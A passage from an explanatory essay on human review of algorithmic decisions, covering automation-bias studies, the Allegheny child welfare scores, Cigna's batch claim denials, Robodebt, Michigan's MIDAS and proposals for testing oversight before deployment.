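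In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this selective adherence, and it did not depend on whether the advice came from a computer. The same pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials might become less alert as their memories of the scandal fade.

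Police officers also trusted advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed the ones that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who rely on intuition in this way can reject a wrong recommendation when their intuition is right, but they will see no reason to object to one that reflects a prejudice they share.

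### Child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

Laboratory participants know that their mistakes will harm nobody, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how well people catch machine errors in real cases. Since August 2016, county staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have used a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk of later events such as the child's removal from home. Staff use it when deciding whether to send someone to investigate, and they need a supervisor's approval to forgo an investigation in the cases with the highest risk of removal.

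For a time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. The error often changed the score only slightly, but it sometimes changed which rule applied.

Staff noticed many of the errors, although nobody had told them about the fault. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right. When social workers visited the families whose displayed scores were too low, they offered services to more than half, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

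Staff were less resistant to scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the program had marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% is not an error rate. But the difference of nine percentage points suggests staff only partly corrected for these mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought several working conditions had helped. Staff heard the original call and could look up the county's records themselves, including some of the information that the program had got wrong. They had also learned to assess cases before the program existed. The researchers wondered whether staff hired afterwards would do as well. This is a serious question for any organisation that introduces such software, because eventually none of its staff will have worked without it.

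Staff in Allegheny County had evidence that the program did not have, while the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence beyond what their system had. A study like this one cannot establish that the extra evidence caused the staff's better result, but it very likely made some difference.

### What 106 experiments found

Results differ between studies partly because some test weak machines and others test strong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

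People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. (A standard deviation measures how far results typically spread around their average.) The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. A rule that requires officials to use AI advice may therefore well improve their decisions, but a rule that adds an official to an accurate machine may make the machine's decisions worse.

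When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, participants alone 55%, and participants with AI advice 69%. For every 1,000 reviews, people therefore introduced 40 more errors than they corrected. When participants had to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but participants alone were right 81% of the time, and participants with AI advice 90%. In that task, people corrected 170 more errors than they introduced for every 1,000 answers.

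The machine's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference came from the reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it cannot tell their good objections from their bad ones.

Averages from so many different experiments hide a lot of variation, and the researchers warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble real workplaces. The experiments are also dated, because AI has become much more accurate since June 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that greater accuracy makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything. In the Chinese knee study, however, the AI was more accurate than the average clinician, and the two together still did better than either alone.

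### Records from job centres and an insurer

Participants in experiments know they are being tested, but records from ordinary workplaces show how rarely some reviewers intervene. The best-known case is Polish job centres, where staff had heavy workloads and were sometimes ordered not to change the category the computer assigned.

The program used data from an interview that staff conducted at a computer. According to GISWatch, an annual series of reports on digital rights, each piece of data received a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 set answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The program put 2% of unemployed people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

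AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, reported in 2019 on a program that used a questionnaire to sort a whole country's unemployed people into three groups. Staff had overruled it in fewer than one case in 100. If they had caught every mistake, the program would have been right more than 99% of the time. That is hard to believe for such a program, so staff almost certainly missed many mistakes, though nobody knows how many.

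Because staff changed fewer than 1% of cases, they could not have raised or lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. This rate may understate how often they disagreed with the program, because an adviser who understood the scoring could have changed the result by entering different answers during the interview. The people being categorised had even less influence over the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied figures from 100 labour offices and called for a right to appeal.

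Reviewers at the American insurer Cigna appear to have had almost no time to check claims. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 on a system that compared the treatment in each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The system sent mismatches to the company's doctors, who could deny them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a common way to speed up payments for treatment patients had already received.

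Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At one minute each, the review would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one doctor. The time saved helps explain why an insurer might want a doctor to sign decisions without considering them carefully.

A quick review can still catch errors. The clinicians in the knee study took about nine seconds per scan with AI advice, down from 14 without it, and they still corrected two thirds of the AI's errors. But they had the scan in front of them and only one thing to look for. No doctor can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's reviewers could not have found any error that required reading it. Their d for such errors would have been zero, even if most of the denials were correct.

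### Conditions that help reviewers

To improve review, an organisation must raise d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, or lower f, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Many common remedies have little evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether they worked, though some individual experiments have tested this.

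Human review looks most promising when reviewers have separate evidence and check it, as staff in Allegheny County apparently did. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's output in a simulated hiring task affected the quality of their decisions. Checking evidence should help reviewers both reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, because they know more about the case.

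The more cases reviewers have to check, the less time they have for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches like learning where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline answers. This was a small workshop study and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

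In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that a warning gave people some protection against an AI's biased suggestions in a classification task. But in one of their experiments, participants with AI support still made more errors than those without it. This is discouraging for the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias.

A warning can also backfire by raising f along with d. Suppose a machine errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors (d) and spoils 2% of the correct outputs (f). The reviewer fixes 30 cases and spoils 18, for a net gain of 12. If a stern warning raises d to 50% and f to 5%, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 45, and the net gain falls to five. A test that counted only the errors caught would show a large improvement. Clear guidance on what justifies an override, which the European professionals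 asked for, might lower f, but the experiment they took part in did not test it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance. Experience with a system may not teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, described an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

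AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors. The table above keeps d at 30% as the machine improves. If d falls to 10% with a machine that errs 2% of the time, the reviewer fixes only two errors in 1,000 cases, and review helps only if f is below about 0.2%. Planting errors, as airports do to test baggage screeners, might keep reviewers alert by making errors seem more common than they are.

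Organisations can also change which outputs reviewers see. In the knee study, the AI was most likely to mislead clinicians when its confidence was low, even though the screen displayed that confidence and the researchers had warned clinicians about low values. Working from the existing results, without repeating the readings, the researchers estimated that hiding the AI's advice on the 16 least helpful scans out of 200 would have prevented 42% of the misleading cases and lost only 3% of the helpful ones. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, suggests that hiding doubtful advice helps when people are better than the AI but not when the AI is better.

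Another approach is to give reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. The reviewer from the first example, who catches 30% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, would fix 18 errors in those 200 decisions and overturn seven correct ones. Accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.1%. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, accuracy would fall to 88.5%.

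The approach has two drawbacks. No reviewer would see the other 40 errors, because the machine was confident about them. Also, if the decisions significantly affect people, the 800 made without a reviewer would be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a European bank would need an exception to make them. Without an exception, the bank would need to have a person review all 1,000 decisions, and with this reviewer it would make 26 more mistakes.

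## Responsibility, dignity and the alternatives to individual review

A reviewer who makes a machine's decisions slightly less accurate may still be worth having if human review serves another purpose. Supporters of the human-decision rule want someone to answer for each decision, and they think people deserve to have another person consider their case. These aims don't depend on the reviewer's error rate, but a reviewer can still fail at both.

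### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse, in which people blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, protecting the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the operators relied on a reading that wrongly indicated there was plenty. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

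Safety rules can make this outcome likely. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Its autopilot had worked correctly under its certification standard, which required only that it give the pilots a set amount of time to take over. Elish pointed out that under such a standard, only the pilots can be judged to have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had apparently been looking at a screen, so she probably deserved some of the blame, but prosecutors charged no one else, including Uber.

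It is much harder to find a caseworker, doctor or recruiter who took the blame in this way for a decision made with software. Elish's account suggests why. She expected crumple zones to form soon after a dramatic accident, around an operator who seemed able to prevent it. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time newspapers reported the overdoses, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. A wrongly refused loan or benefit is more like a Therac-25 overdose than a plane crash, because the mistake may take years to come out and there is no dramatic accident for reporters to cover.

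The closest civilian case involved people who worked with a faulty program but did not review its decisions. Between 1999 and 2015, British prosecutors charged more than 900 people who ran local post offices, relying on an accounting program called Horizon that reported shortfalls where no money was missing. The managers' contracts made them liable for the shortfalls, and they could not inspect the software.

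Blaming the person in the loop is sometimes fair. Crootof and colleagues thought it legitimate when that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up. A benefits officer with a daily quota and no access to the claimant's payslips could not check a decision in the same way, and the officer's signature would mainly give the agency someone to blame.

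European law reduces this danger by putting most of the legal liability on organisations. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, not its staff in Kraków, and the AI Act gives duties to the employer but none to the recruiter who oversees a hiring program. The employer can still discipline the recruiter. In the United States, according to Crootof and colleagues, judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots. Requiring a human decider makes it easy to name someone as responsible, but that person is really responsible only if they could have decided otherwise.

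### Adding a person without deciding why

Lawmakers rarely specify what they want the person to do. This is central to the "MABA-MABA trap" that Crootof and colleagues described. Lawmakers reason that because humans are flexible and computers are consistent, a combination should be both. But the combination can have neither quality if the human is slow and biased and the computer works too fast for the human to consider anything properly. Unless lawmakers specify the person's role, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked.

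Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may fill several of them:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt to unusual circumstances or counter bias | A doctor knows that a patient refuses the blood transfusions a program assumes are available |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot |
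| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or dispute | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the affected person | A judge, not a program, sentences a defendant |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A doctor takes responsibility for a diagnosis made with software |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer signs a form |
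| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each automated trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human in work | A driver stays in a self-driving truck |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, someone who explains a decision only needs to understand it, and a scapegoat needs neither ability. The purposes can also conflict. Keeping a human judge may be worthwhile for the defendant's dignity even if a program would predict reoffending better, but keeping a truck driver who causes accidents is hard to justify as a way to save the driver's job.

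How much each role matters depends on the setting. Crootof and colleagues note that someone facing prison arguably has a claim to a human decision, whereas an incoming missile has no such claim before it is shot down. The dignity argument for human control of weapons therefore applies to strikes on people, but hardly at all to the missile defence systems that armed forces automated first.

European law mixes several of these roles. Crootof and colleagues found it odd that the draft AI Act treated harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, as a matter of product safety. Article 14 of the final Act takes the same approach. This approach works reasonably well for a program that misreads CVs, but it is much less clear how a stop button would help an applicant who feels degraded because a program has judged their character.

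The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the state's law reserving denials of care for clinicians. The law has a good corrective purpose, since doctors know things that an insurer's software may not, but it also serves their professional interest in protecting their work. Crootof and colleagues want people to state such motives openly, because if accuracy is the only concern, improving the program might cost less than adding a doctor.

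They recommend that lawmakers specify the human's role or require the organisation using the system to do so. A regulator could scrutinise an organisation less if it defends its answer well, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign of bad faith. This is good advice but harder to follow than it sounds, because legislators often agree on a human decider when each can imagine a different reason for having one, and naming the reason might break up the majority.

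### The case for a human decider

Lee Bygrave, who studied Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, worried that an organisation might treat a person's "data shadow", the picture of them in its files, as more authoritative than the person. On this view an automated refusal is an insult even if it is correct, because the applicant had no part in defining who they are.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the dignity argument from a weak one. In the strong version, a human decider is more respectful simply because they are human. In the weak version, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant or taking account of unusual facts. The weak version is easier to defend. It also gives inspectors something to check, since they can find out whether an official listened but not whether being human made the official's refusal more respectful. Some supporters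 of the weak version may not like that it would no longer require a person if a machine could do those things as well as one.

Courts and public offices have traditionally let people meet the person who decides their case. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argued that this meeting makes people feel heard, and that lawyers take it for granted because the law has always relied on human deciders. Human deciders also have discretion, so they can use common sense and prevent gross injustice when a rule fits a case badly. Following the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, Koulu argued that even the slowness of courts may be useful, because pauses give judges time to think. People who use software to speed up courts may remove those pauses without realizing they had a purpose.

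Two American legal scholars, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argue on grounds of equality that people should be judged by someone who could in principle stand in their place. A program does not meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it cannot end up as a defendant. The argument does not depend on how accurate the software is, so improving the software would not answer it. It is strongest for criminal courts, and it would be strange to apply it to a phone contract.

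The story of Catherine Taylor, which the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told and Huq retold, illustrates the case for discretion. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Crootof and colleagues also cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their views depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for the particular decision or compiled by a third party than on who or what decided. A bank that wants rejected applicants to feel fairly treated might therefore do better to ask them for their own records than to add a loan officer.

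### A well-calibrated machine instead

Huq considered these arguments and concluded that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. When people and machines can make the same predictions, machines often make fewer errors. In one study of domestic violence arraignments, where judges decide whether to release defendants, researchers estimated that following a program's forecasts would cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. A right that returned such decisions to people could therefore lead to more victims.

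Huq thought a machine might in some ways protect dignity better than an official. Someone who appears before a benefits officer must expose their problems to a powerful stranger, who may rush the case or dislike them. A machine is impersonal and does not judge anyone's character as an officer might. Huq mentioned users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggested that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same.

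This is a good objection to the strong version of the dignity argument, which assumes that people feel more respected when a human, rather than a machine, decides their case, though only some do. It is a weaker objection to a right to ask for a human, because a claimant who prefers the machine need not use that right.

Huq took Taylor's argument seriously but did not think it justified a human decision for everyone. Extra hearings take time and money, and the burden may fall on the people they are meant to help. Huq also did not accept that a hope for mercy could support a right, because officials are free to refuse mercy.

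Huq tentatively proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 borrowers given a 20% risk of default do default. Huq used the phrase more broadly, to mean a program that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry. Huq left open what such a program would need to do to respect privacy, equality and due process. Part of the difficulty is that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, a program generally cannot equalise every measure of error between them, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

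Writing in 2020, Huq thought machine decisions unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what the program should predict, or where the decision involves an ethical judgement. Critics of teacher evaluation software, for instance, argue that no available measure captures what a teacher contributes. Language models can now read a claimant's letter and write a reasoned reply, so it is less obvious that only a human can take in an unexpected explanation. But a fluent reply does not prove that the explanation affected the result.

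A more serious problem is that good calibration is a property of a whole program, while Taylor complained about one decision. Suppose a housing agency checks 100,000 applicants and its well-calibrated program wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Those 500 people are still without housing assistance. They need some way to correct the mistake, whether or not a human provides it.

An individual would also find the right hard to enforce, since proving that a program is badly calibrated requires data on thousands of other people. Huq doubted that scattered individuals could use a right to a human decision to limit the power of governments and large companies, and the same doubt applies to this alternative. It would probably work better as a duty that a regulator enforces, combined with a right to have individual mistakes corrected.

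### People who only appear to decide

Both sides of this argument assume that people know whether a human or a machine is deciding. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. A system can therefore have a human in the loop whom people don't see, or only appear to have one.

They call the first "skeuomorphic humanity". In design, a skeuomorph is a feature that imitates an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. A human can likewise be a decoration on an automated process. For example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office refuses to register a car because the driver brought a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver argues because a person is there, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. Token reviewers, whose situation Wagner called quasi-automation,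 are another example.

The second is "faux automation", in which hidden people do work that a machine appears to do. Google's Duplex assistant, which phoned restaurants to book tables, was supposed to be automatic. In 2019 Google admitted that a human started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped in on about 15% of the others.

Each possibility misleads people who want to complain. The driver wastes effort persuading the clerk, who cannot help, and may never ask who wrote the rule. Someone whose post a hidden moderator has deleted blames the algorithm, when the real problem may be the moderator's training. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that the public suffers too, because voters cannot debate whether to automate a decision if they do not know it has already been automated.

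Having a person communicate an automated decision can still be worthwhile. A doctor who tells a patient about a fatal illness is doing something valuable even if software made the diagnosis. But the patient should know that the doctor is delivering the result and did not reach it alone. Otherwise the patient may rely on the diagnosis as if the doctor had independently confirmed it.

Token human review can be worse than an openly automated decision, because a person who receives a letter signed by an official has less reason to ask for a human to review the decision.

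### Robodebt and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes people who were doing useful work. Before the scheme began, compliance officers looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year between tax records and reported income, and they could ask employers for payslips. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The tax records showed income for a whole year, but Australians report their earnings to the benefits agency every fortnight, so the scheme averaged the annual figure over 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits. The scheme would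 then demand money back unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

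Putting a human in the loop would not by itself have fixed Robodebt, because an officer told to apply the average would have sent the same demand as the software, only more slowly. Under the old system, officers protected people by routinely collecting evidence. Payslips, for instance, would have shown that the person in the example owed nothing. The government ended that practice when it removed the officers, and it moved the burden of proof to people who were often least able to meet it.

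The royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken its code of conduct. The front-line staff did not become a moral crumple zone. The inquiry's slow pace was hard on the victims, but it probably helped to assign blame to the right people.

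Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without a human. The agency's program, MIDAS, looked for fraud in benefit claims and sent questionnaires to the people it suspected, often to online mailboxes they no longer checked. If they did not answer, it found them guilty and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without a human were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. By August 2017 the state had reversed 44,000 findings and refunded $21 million.

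The reviewers made a great difference, though perhaps not as great as these figures suggest, since the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. They were still a poor safeguard, because 44% of the people they judged to have committed fraud were wrongly accused. The class action settlement promised a human in every fraud case, but that did not by itself make the reviewers more accurate.

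### Testing oversight before using it

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed more than 40 policies that call for human oversight and concluded in 2022 that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the harm. The title compares the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

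Green proposed moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. An agency could no longer defend a bad program by pointing to the official who checks it.

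The obvious objection to testing reviewers is cost. Suppose that a benefits program gets 10% of cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of those errors helps only if they wrongly change fewer than 3.3% of the correct decisions. An agency could test its reviewers on 100 wrong decisions and 1,000 correct ones, which would measure the share of errors they catch to within about nine percentage points and the share of correct decisions they wrongly change to within about one. At 15 minutes per case, the test would take 275 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time. A national benefits agency can easily afford that. A small town that wants software to prioritise housing repairs may not be able to, so it would make sense for several towns to share a test or for the duty to test to depend on the stakes.

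Delay is a stronger objection, because the existing process may be worse than the new one. Huq described how Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer of them. If a city has to spend months justifying a good program, dangerous pipes stay in use longer. An agency can shorten the delay by running the program alongside its existing process, without acting on the results, while it gathers the evidence. A lighter test would also be reasonable for a program that can only add inspections or benefits, since its mistakes do less damage than a wrongful accusation of fraud.

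Public approval is the least convincing part of Green's proposal. Australian ministers had approved Robodebt and put it in the 2015 budget, but they lacked a sound legal basis or chose not to look for one. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A duty to publish the justification might have exposed the conflict before the first letter went out, but a vote without that information would probably have changed nothing.

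It is also unclear what "works" should mean. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) asks whether human involvement should be judged by decision quality and error rates or by something else, and criticises EU law for assuming that humans are trustworthy because their flaws are familiar. The answer depends on the reviewer's role. The agency should count errors if the reviewer is there to catch them. If the purpose is to let claimants be heard, the agency could ask them whether anyone listened, and check whether anything they said ever changed a decision. Green's test therefore needs the clear statement of purpose that Crootof and colleagues asked for. With that statement, the proposal is better than just requiring a person, because it would have identified both a useless reviewer and a program that no reviewer could fix.

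### What civilian settings have that a battlefield lacks

Such testing is easier in a benefits office than in a war. Civilian organisations generally have more time, the people affected can appeal or complain, and records may later show whether a decision was right. Each of these advantages depends on conditions that organisations often fail to meet.

Unlike the Patriot crews, most organisations that decide on loans, jobs and benefits can take days, though they may prefer to save the time. Cigna's doctors faced no emergency when they denied claims in batches. Some civilian decisions are urgent, such as blocking a stolen bank card. For those, it is sensible to let the machine act and have a person available soon afterwards.

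An appeal can restore a benefit or reopen a job application, but nothing can reverse a fatal strike, so it is reasonable to accept some automated civilian decisions that would be unacceptable in war. The case for accepting them is weaker when people suffer lasting harm before an appeal is decided. A refund two years later does not undo an eviction, and winning an appeal against an insurer does little for a patient whose cancer has since spread. Where the harm comes quickly, the decision should not take effect until the person has had a chance to respond.

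A civilian decision also affects an identifiable person, who usually knows facts that the organisation does not. A claimant can produce a payslip, for example, whereas armed forces rarely hear from the people they target, before or after an attack. But an organisation can easily waste this advantage, as Michigan did by sending questionnaires to mailboxes that nobody read. Complaints also reveal mainly one kind of error, since hardly anyone complains about a loan they should not have received.

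Outcome data could be the most useful difference between military and civilian decisions. After an air strike, it may never become clear who the dead were. A hospital can find out which patients turned out to have cancer, and so measure how often its software and its doctors were wrong. This is harder for lenders and employers, who don't see how the people they rejected would have done. If a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, it knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong, but not how many of the other 400 would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending small amounts to a random 40 of those it would normally refuse. If 30 of them repaid, the bank would learn that its program was turning away many good customers. A loan officer could not have shown this as clearly by reading the applications, however carefully.
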